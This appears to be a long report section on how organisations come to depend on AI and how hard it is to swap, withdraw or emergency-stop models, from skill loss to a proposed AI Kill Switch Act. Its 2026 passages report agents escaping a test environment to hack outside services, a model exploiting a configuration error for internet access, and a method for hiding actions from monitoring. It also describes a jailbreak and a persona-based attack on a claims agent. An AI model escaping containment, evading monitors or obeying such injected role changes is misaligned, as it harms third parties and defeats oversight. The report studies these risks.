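The evidence of skill loss is strongest for individuals, especially learners. The experiments with pupils and programmers show that AI help can leave people less able to work alone, although the hint-giving chatbot and cover letter studies show that this depends on how people use it. For experts, the evidence is one worrying Polish study and a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss. These findings justify measuring doctors' unaided performance regularly, but they don't establish that most experts who use AI are losing their skills.

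The accounting firm is the best example of the whole process Kim and colleagues describe, from reliance on software to disruption when it was withdrawn. The software did a narrow task by following tax rules, so the process is older than modern language models. The firm's staff were recovering the skill within about two years, which suggests that such dependence can be reversed. They might not have managed this if the supplier had closed and the head of the unit had retired.

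Kim and colleagues rely on scenarios for societies and countries, which can show how a national failure might unfold but not that one has begun. The studies of doctors, pupils and programmers tested people one at a time. None counted how many people in a profession could still do the work unaided, or how many of those were about to retire. A country could lose a skill through retirements even if every individual test result was normal.

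## Observation of deployed AI: swaps, retirements and pauses

AI suppliers release new models every few months and usually withdraw the old ones within a few years, so their customers have to change models far more often than a bank changes its core system. In 2026, a government order led one company to withdraw its newest model from all users at once, and a dispute between two other companies threatened programmers' access to several other models. Most of the organisations affected had relied on these systems for a few years at most.

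### How AI becomes part of the work

Suppose an insurer starts using a language model to summarise claims for lost luggage. Over two years, it builds more and more of its work around the model:

| Layer | At the insurer | What a change of model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | A program sends the customer's email to the model and receives a reply | Change the model's name and account details, and sometimes the format of the request |
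| Prompts and tests | Staff have written instructions for the model and collected 500 old claims with known correct answers | Run the tests again and rewrite any instructions that the new model follows differently |
| Data and tools | The model looks up policies and past claims | Check every connection, and repeat any training on the insurer's own data |
| Agents with permissions | An agent pays claims under £200 without asking anyone | Test again what the agent does with its access |
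| Redesigned jobs | Ten people check doubtful cases, where 40 used to handle every claim | Teach staff to spot new kinds of mistake and revise the procedures |

The insurer can change the model call in an afternoon, but the tests take longer, and a better score isn't enough to show that the swap is safe. Suppose the old model gets 480 of the 500 test claims right and the new one gets 485. If the new model avoids 17 of the old mistakes but makes 12 new ones, somebody has to check whether any of those 12 would cause trouble later, for example by putting a payment in the wrong currency. A model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so the insurer may need to run the tests several times.

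The agent needs the most careful testing because it can spend money. A dishonest customer might tell the agent in a claim that it is now a senior manager who can approve anything. According to Eddy (2026), in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, persuading a model to adopt a persona is a common way around its safeguards. The new model may not ignore such messages, even if the old one did.

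Companies can make it easier to switch models by putting software between their programs and the model, so that the programs work the same way whichever model they use. This software handles the model call and some of the connections to data, but staff still have to test the prompts and the agent.

Changing the model means repairing prompts and connections, whereas giving up AI altogether would mean finding 30 more people who can assess a claim. With invented but plausible figures, two engineers paid £2,000 a week each to change the model over six weeks would cost £24,000, while 30 claims handlers paid £30,000 a year would cost £900,000 every year. The insurer would also have to train the new handlers, and some of the ten who remain may have lost the skill of assessing a claim from the start.

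### How often customers change models

Some of the best usage records come from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of its traffic (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Most groups of users who took up a new model had largely dropped it within a few months, but a few groups stayed much longer. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think people stay with the first model that solves their particular problem, because they then build their work around it.

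OpenRouter's users probably change models more readily than most companies do, since easy switching is the main reason to use the service. Some users who seem to have dropped a model may have started getting it directly from its maker. OpenRouter, which helped write the study, benefits if customers think they should be able to switch models.

The available figures for companies come from a survey by the investor Menlo Ventures (2025). Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that 11% of the teams surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe its customers stay.

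If these figures are roughly right, about three-quarters of teams changed their model within a year, but only one in nine changed supplier. That supplier-switching rate is still more than ten times the rate at which British customers change cloud provider, though the CMA's figure covers a whole market and Menlo's covers only the people it surveyed.

Evidence on how much work it takes to modernise software that includes AI is much weaker, and the two experts whom Eddy interviewed disagree. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC expects it to be "10 times harder" than modernising ordinary software, which people already find difficult. Karen Panetta, a fellow of the engineering association IEEE, points out that engineers ought to retest any software after a change, and names only a few extra tasks specific to AI, such as retraining the model and reworking prompts. Neither gives measurements.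 They may have different customers in mind, because Nadkarni is most worried about companies that have tied a model closely into their workflows.

Nadkarni also thinks that many of the largest costs come after the change. Other programs react differently to the new model's answers, and staff revise procedures they had based on the old model. A company that records only its engineers' time would miss most of these costs.

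### When a supplier retires a model

A bank that owns its mainframe can keep using it long after the manufacturer wants the bank to replace it. But most AI customers use a *hosted model*, which runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can switch it off. However, companies can download some models and run them on their own machines, and the Pentagon had a version of Claude that Anthropic could not shut down.

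Eddy reports that a supplier typically runs the old and new models side by side while it moves customers across. Once it has retired the old model, it can use the hardware for something else. A company that has built its own software on the old model has to do much of the migration itself. The supplier sets the date, so a customer that isn't ready may be unable to postpone the work.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from its ChatGPT app. Users objected strongly. Some missed GPT-4o's manner, and others complained that their usual prompts no longer gave the same results. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. The six months between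 the two attempts had given most users time to move, and newer models had improved.

Regular retirements may help customers, because a company that has to change models every year or so has a reason to keep its tests up to date and staff who know how to make the change. A bank that last replaced its core banking system in 1985 has neither. But Menlo's figures suggest that most of these changes are to a newer model from the same supplier, which gives a company little practice in leaving that supplier.

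### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program that software developers use to write code with help from AI models made by several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. OpenAI's contract allowed it to leave if Cursor changed owners. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would, and proposed 12 November as the final day.

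OpenAI said its experience with Musk's companies gave it no confidence that SpaceX would keep to its terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Musk had admitted in court that his AI company, xAI, had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with new models in the meantime.

Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare, the longest notice the contract allowed, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. He had good reason to play down the loss, and that figure doesn't show how the traffic was spread among users. If every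 user sent one request in 20 to OpenAI, hardly anyone would suffer, but if one user in 20 relied on OpenAI for everything, those users would have to change how they worked.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three options for developers who use OpenAI's models in Cursor. They could choose another company's model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account and pay OpenAI directly. The last option would keep the chat window and some agents working, but not automatic code completion, background agents or scheduled automations. A developer who only asked questions could therefore carry on almost as before, but one who had set up automations would have to rebuild them.

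These accounts all date from before the cut-off, when Cursor was still trying to persuade OpenAI to change its mind, so they don't establish whether access ended on 12 November or how users coped. They show that a customer can lose a model that works well, at a price it is willing to pay, because the supplier dislikes the customer's new owner. Cursor was well placed to handle the loss because it already offered several companies' models, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor.

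### Three stops in 2026

AI developers also stopped some of their own systems in 2026:

| Stop | What stopped | What kept running | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | Access for all customers | Anthropic's older models | 19 days | No figure |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Some training of its latest models, and some internal use | Smaller training runs, other research and customers' products | Two weeks, but longer for some work | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
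| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Apparently customers' services | 11 days | No figure |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected cybersecurity partners that had fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived.

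Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the danger was small, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day with a stricter filter. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which makes the product slightly less useful for some programmers.

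During the suspension, every call to Fable 5 returned an error, and retrying did not help. *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a guide for developers, recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that already received the requests Fable 5's safeguards blocked. For many customers, the fallback was therefore the model they had been using the week before. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown "commercially costly" but does not estimate the cost.

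Few customers could have redesigned jobs around Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. Its suspension is good evidence that a supplier can withdraw a hosted model worldwide at once, but it shows little about what would happen if a supplier withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for five years, especially if it withdrew the older models too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.

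OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, along with much of the work on a new model called Astra. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

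The new safeguards include monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. When the monitoring system detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Even in these cases, an agent that can break into other companies' computers could therefore carry on for about an hour after detection.

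The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

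For part of the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

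These pauses mostly delayed future products. The August pause left customers' products running, so it does not show whether customers could have managed without them. The September pause is slightly more informative because OpenAI also stopped using its best models internally. It could evidently do without them for 11 days, though nobody outside the company knows how much research it lost.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

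Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a way to slow or stop systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

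The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents. These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing an unintended goal. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage would also count. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

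A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A fine that size would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from it, or $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to lose its customers.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack.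 He also fears that companies would do only the minimum that the law required.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

The bill does little about users' dependence. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider whether suppliers should move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier model, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill itself does not require a backup or a plan for such disruption. A company that received a shutdown order would have to notify users only as far as practicable. An earlier model would help the luggage insurer only if it did not have the same fault.

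Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an order against one supplier would immediately break customers' agents that work only with that supplier's model. Gartner, which sells technology advice, wants companies to build systems that can switch to another model, including one on their own servers. TechTarget reports that some companies are already asking AI suppliers for shutdown powers in their contracts. A customer that used those powers would still have to find another way to do the work.

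The EU's DORA rules put part of that responsibility on users by requiring financial firms to plan and test how they would leave an important technology supplier. Under the American bill, a hospital could replace the staff who book its appointments with an AI agent and have no duty to plan for the government ordering the agent's supplier to switch it off.

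## How far the precedent predicts the entrenchment of AI

A hospital that replaces its booking staff with an AI agent could still cancel the contract ten years later, but several writers on AI risk argue that by then it would not dare to. They argue that if enough organisations end up in that position, people will lose control of AI without ever having agreed to give it up.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

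1. Organisations will integrate AI deeply into important work.
2. The more deeply they integrate it, the more it will cost to remove.
3. At some point, nobody with the right to remove it will be willing to pay that cost.
4. From then on, the AI's access to money, data and equipment will work like possession, even though people can formally revoke it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge fall behind. The systems write emails at first and later run departments and supply chains, and firms then need more AI to keep up. The paper calls the result "irreversible entanglement". By then people have lost the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods.

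AI has been compared to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, but the comparison only partly supports the argument that AI will become entrenched. No country would give up electricity, but countries can replace the sources that supply it. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, maintaining its supply from other sources.

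*Can't we just unplug it?* counts dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to switch off, along with how quickly it gains power and its ability to copy itself. The essay predicts that early resistance to unplugging AI may come as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. The protests that led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o fit this prediction, although OpenAI retired the model six months later.

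Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that safety engineers use to find hazards. One hazard they list is a person who sees that an AI system ought to go offline but is unwilling to act. Shutting it down might lose revenue, cause a service to fail or lead investors to object. The reason may also be psychological, since a manager who has staked her reputation on a system may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, warn that if AI runs power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down could disrupt civilisation.

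These authors disagree about how permanent the dependence would be. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, but rates society's dependence on AI only "difficult" to reverse.

Barnett also separates stopping the development of AI from giving up the AI that people already use. Under the plan he analyses, governments would ban the training of more powerful models but let existing ones run unless they were catastrophically dangerous. A society that depended on today's AI could accept this ban and keep using that AI. But if rival states could not trust each other's monitoring, they might have to power down their chips and lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

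### The case for expecting control to last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work before a new technology is much use to them. Organisations also adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to develop controls such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want these controls because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly errors to be good business.

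Hendrycks and his co-authors think competition rewards firms that hand over decisions to AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it punishes firms that do so carelessly. The accounting firm that forgot how to handle fixed assets supports the first view, since leaving the work to software saved it time for seven years, but that software rarely made mistakes. Neglect probably helps a firm compete if errors stay hidden for years, but hurts it if they show quickly.

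Narayanan and Kapoor also write about control, which is different from removal. A company can keep a system within strict limits and still be unable to do without it, so both sides could be right about the same company.

### Testing the premises

The first premise, deep integration, already makes it hard for some organisations to swap one model for another. The Pentagon, for example, had built workflows and agents around Claude within about two years. For a withdrawal of function, the premise depends on whether an organisation has redesigned its jobs around AI of any kind. The civilian agencies that blocked Claude within hours probably had not, and there are no good figures on how many organisations have. An emergency stop is hardest where work would halt at once, but many office uses of AI can wait until the next day. The premise is therefore still mostly a forecast for withdrawals and emergency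 stops.

Evidence from older systems strongly supports the second premise, that integration makes a system harder to remove, when the removal is a swap. At the manufacturing site described in the theory section, each new connection made the next attempt at a swap harder. The premise also holds for withdrawal, because experienced staff leave and skills fade. It does not hold for every emergency stop, because even a chemical plant that depends completely on its controllers can have a safe way to stop. An organisation that integrates AI deeply could design one too.

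The third premise, that nobody will pay, is weakest for swaps. American agencies had modernised 28 of the 65 old systems on GAO's 2019 list by early 2025, and those were some of the hardest cases in the government. Commonwealth Bank paid A$1.1 billion for its swap. Owners of old systems often pay late, and some never pay, but "nobody will pay" is too strong. Somebody else may also pay, as when Congress agreed to cover costs that rural telephone companies could not afford.

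Hardly any organisation has deliberately withdrawn automation from a large job and given the work back to people. The premise that organisations cannot practically switch such systems off predicts this, but the same would happen if organisations were content with their machines. The accounting firm withdrew its software by mistake and needed about two years to relearn one narrow task. The premise fails for emergency stops when the danger is obvious and the stop is short. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country within hours of a network failure, although it knew this would be very expensive.

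The fourth premise is ambiguous. "Works like possession" could mean only that nobody will take the access away, which is true of many bank systems. It could also mean that the system or its supplier can use the access without restriction. This stronger claim doesn't follow, because an owner can usually restrict a system without removing it.

The luggage insurer in the previous section uses an agent to pay claims under £200. Suppose the agent pays 750 of the 1,000 claims the insurer gets each week. The insurer then discovers a fault and lowers the limit to £50, which sends 300 more claims a week to its staff. If one person can assess 25 claims a week, the insurer needs 12 more people, compared with 30 if it removed the agent altogether. An insurer that can't hire 30 assessors may still be able to hire 12, and so keep some control over an agent it cannot remove.

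Old software does not act to keep itself running, so the precedent is silent on AI systems that might.

### Similar products from competing suppliers

Core banking systems differ in their data formats and rules, so a bank that changes supplier has to rebuild hundreds of connections. Language models take in text and return text, so a program that sends an email to one model can usually send it to another after small changes. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified systems. Changing AI suppliers is therefore likely to be easier than changing core banking suppliers.

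Switching AI suppliers may become harder. Suppliers profit when customers find it hard to leave, and they now sell agents, stored memory of past work and connections to other programs, all of which are harder to move to another supplier than a question. Developers who had built automations on OpenAI's models in Cursor faced that difficulty when OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a physical form of lock-in: AI depends on large data centres and complex supply chains, which are costly to change once established. Anyone who has spent billions on a data centre has a strong reason to oppose a general withdrawal of AI, even if customers can still switch suppliers.

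### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI could also weaken the precedent by making it cheaper to leave an old system. The most impressive example is Bun, a tool that runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the work with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he had good reason to present the result favourably.

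The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the rewrite was done. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in four groups, which rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change went through two reviews for faults before Claude saved it. The new code would not yet compile into a working program, and Claude took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors. The whole project took 11 days, and Sumner spent most of that time reading the output. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the process that was producing the code.

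Sumner writes that Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any yet released, which supports the claim.

Bun's test suite, which Willison calls a crucial enabling factor, made much of this possible. It contains about a million individual checks and is written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, instead of in Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. Whenever the new version failed a check, Claude had a specific fault to correct.

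### Translating COBOL

The independent evidence on COBOL is less encouraging and harder to interpret. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 94 COBOL programs written by other people into Python, a modern language. He counted 54 of the translations (57%) as failures, either because his software found an error or because it could not check them, so some may have been correct. The test, in April 2026, used one model and limited the length of its answers. Blain's company makes the checking software, so it has an interest in AI translation looking unreliable.

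Blain's paper gives an example, which he made up, of an error that ordinary tests miss. A simplified tax program charges 24% on incomes up to and including $191,950, and 32% on incomes above that. Suppose a translator writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass, but somebody who earns exactly $191,950 is billed $61,424 instead of $46,068.

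A mathematical proof can cover every possible income at once, but its result can differ from what the program actually does. Blain's tool translates COBOL by fixed rules and then tries to prove that both versions always give the same results. It proved this for 153 of the 291 programs by other people that it could begin to check. In an earlier test, he ran 49 of the programs it had proved equivalent, and 24 gave a different result from the one in the proof. The tool had proved that the translation matched its own model of COBOL, which leaves out some of what COBOL does when it runs.

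Rounding is one of the things it leaves out. If a program divides £50 by 12 and stores the result in a field with two decimal places, COBOL normally drops the remaining digits and keeps £4.16. Twelve such payments come to £49.92. A translation that keeps every digit pays £50, and across a million such accounts the difference would be £80,000.

Business programs are harder still. Blain's checker could not model any of the 75 programs he tried from start to finish, all taken from two public demonstration systems that resemble business software. *AgentModernize* (2026) tested AI on modernising business rules, and the better of two methods scored 48.9% on a banking scenario. In another scenario, the system got 9 of 11 rules right, but when it used feedback to fix the other two, it broke seven that had worked.

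### Does a bank's code resemble Bun's?

Bun's code is public and has a million checks, whereas much of a bank's code is confidential and some of the bank's rules are recorded nowhere else. Researchers therefore have little realistic material to test on. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) notes that COBOL representative of working mainframes is rarely public, and *CoSTAR* (2026) reports that COBOL makes up only 0.0186% of the programming text in one large collection. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduces 143 pairs of COBOL and Java programs for testing translation, but these are short exercises, so a high score on them would be weak evidence that a model could translate a bank's ledger code.

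*CoSTAR* also mentions a reported plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use AI to translate more than 60 million lines of government COBOL into a modern language, about 112 times as much code as Bun had. With enough computers, AI might write the new version in weeks, but officials would then have to verify that it still paid everyone the right amount.

A bank can test the new version against the old system. AI could write the programs that compare the two versions' balances and investigate the differences, and this may help banks more than the translation does. The comparison would still miss rules that rarely apply.

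Cheaper code also reduces only part of the cost of removing a system, because the replacement can still fail. TSB moved its data correctly and still locked many customers out of their accounts. In the worked example from the theory section, replacing a system cost $40 million, and a 2% chance of a $1 billion failure added $20 million in expected losses. If AI halves the replacement cost but the chance of failure rises to 4% because the bank understands the new code less well, the expected total stays at $60 million.

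AI will probably make it cheaper to replace software that has good tests. For a bank's core system, the evidence so far supports only a modest reduction in cost, although code translation tools are improving quickly and a test from April 2026 may already understate what they can do. AI also makes it easier to replace one AI model with another, because the new model can rewrite the prompts and test the workflows that a company built for the old one. This doesn't help a company that wants to return the work to people.

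### Judgement without a specification

Older business software mostly kept records and applied fixed rules. If a bank's interest program stopped, a clerk with the rules and a calculator could work out what a customer was owed. An AI system may judge which insurance claims look dishonest or which satellite images need attention. No formula gives the right answer in these cases, so people who take over from the system need experience as well as instructions. The Polish doctors who seemed to lose skill were highly experienced, and a hospital could not train replacements in a few weeks.

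AI models also have no full specification from which to build a replacement. COBOL code fully specifies what a program does, and a patient engineer can work through it line by line even if nobody understands it at the start. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read that way. If a supplier retires a hosted model, the customer usually has no copy of it.

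This makes an exact replacement impossible, but one is often unnecessary. A bank balance has to be right to the penny, but a summary of a lost-luggage claim can vary, as it would if another clerk wrote it. The missing specification causes the most trouble where other software depends on small details of the answers, or where an agent can act without anyone checking.

AI can also spread through an organisation faster than older systems did. In the worked example, the cost of removal grew by 15% a year, and removal was no longer worth the cost after about 8.6 years. If the cost doubled every year, that point would come after about 21 months, and directors who review their technology once a year would have one meeting at which to act. However, dependence that builds up in 21 months is shallower, because most of the people who did the work before are still there and remember how to do it.

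### The same fault in every model

A few AI models serve very large numbers of organisations. Three companies already dominate core processing for small American banks, but their customers often run separate versions with their own settings. Customers of a hosted model may all use the same version, so a fault, or an order like the one against Claude Fable 5, can affect all of them on the same day.

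Sharing a model also weakens the fallback. A hospital whose booking system fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital or hire temporary staff. If every hospital in the region uses the same model and that model fails, they all need the same temporary staff at once. The third premise is stronger for a whole country than for a single organisation, because a single hospital that withdraws AI can borrow help from others, but that help runs out as more hospitals withdraw it.

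Swapping models does not help if every available model shares the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that systems sharing models, data or instructions may make the same errors together, though they offer no measurements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

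The 60% figure comes from test questions, which are very different from dangerous faults in a hospital, so it can't be applied directly. But Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that every other model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, customers who moved to one of those models for safety would have gained little. Competition between suppliers makes AI easier to replace than a bank's core system, but changing supplier doesn't help when all models share a fault. The organisation then has to restrict what its AI can do, give the work to people or accept the risk.

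### Which predictions survive

The ratings below describe how well the record of older systems and the first AI removals supports each prediction. A low rating means that the record offers little support, not that the prediction is unlikely.

| Prediction | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation that has built important work around one AI model will often need months to replace it | High | The Pentagon took seven months, and replacements of older systems met the same hidden connections |
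| Most organisations will still manage the swap if they have to | Fairly high | Several suppliers sell similar models, and owners of much older systems have often succeeded |
| An emergency stop will do serious damage where important work has no tested fallback | Fairly high | TSB's telephone lines and branches failed along with its website, while plants designed to stop can do so safely |
| Organisations that cut staff after adopting AI will struggle to give the work back to people | Moderate | Staff leave and skills can fade, but nobody has measured this across a whole organisation over many years |
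| AI will become entrenched faster than bank software did | Low to moderate | It can spread faster, but no organisation has yet depended on language models for decades |
| Society will become unable to switch AI off at any acceptable cost | Low | No older system is comparable in scale, and the argument rests on analogy |

Survivorship bias in the record of old systems makes entrenchment look more common than it is. AI removals so far probably have the opposite effect, making AI look easier to remove than it will be in ten years, because they have all come early.

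The record doesn't fully support the prediction of "irreversible entanglement". For that prediction to come true, organisations would have to lose the ability to withdraw the function, in so many places at once that they couldn't help one another. Older systems show how a single organisation can lose that ability, usually over many years and with several chances to turn back. None of them is an example of a whole economy losing it, and Barnett's rating of "difficult" to reverse fits them better than "irreversible".
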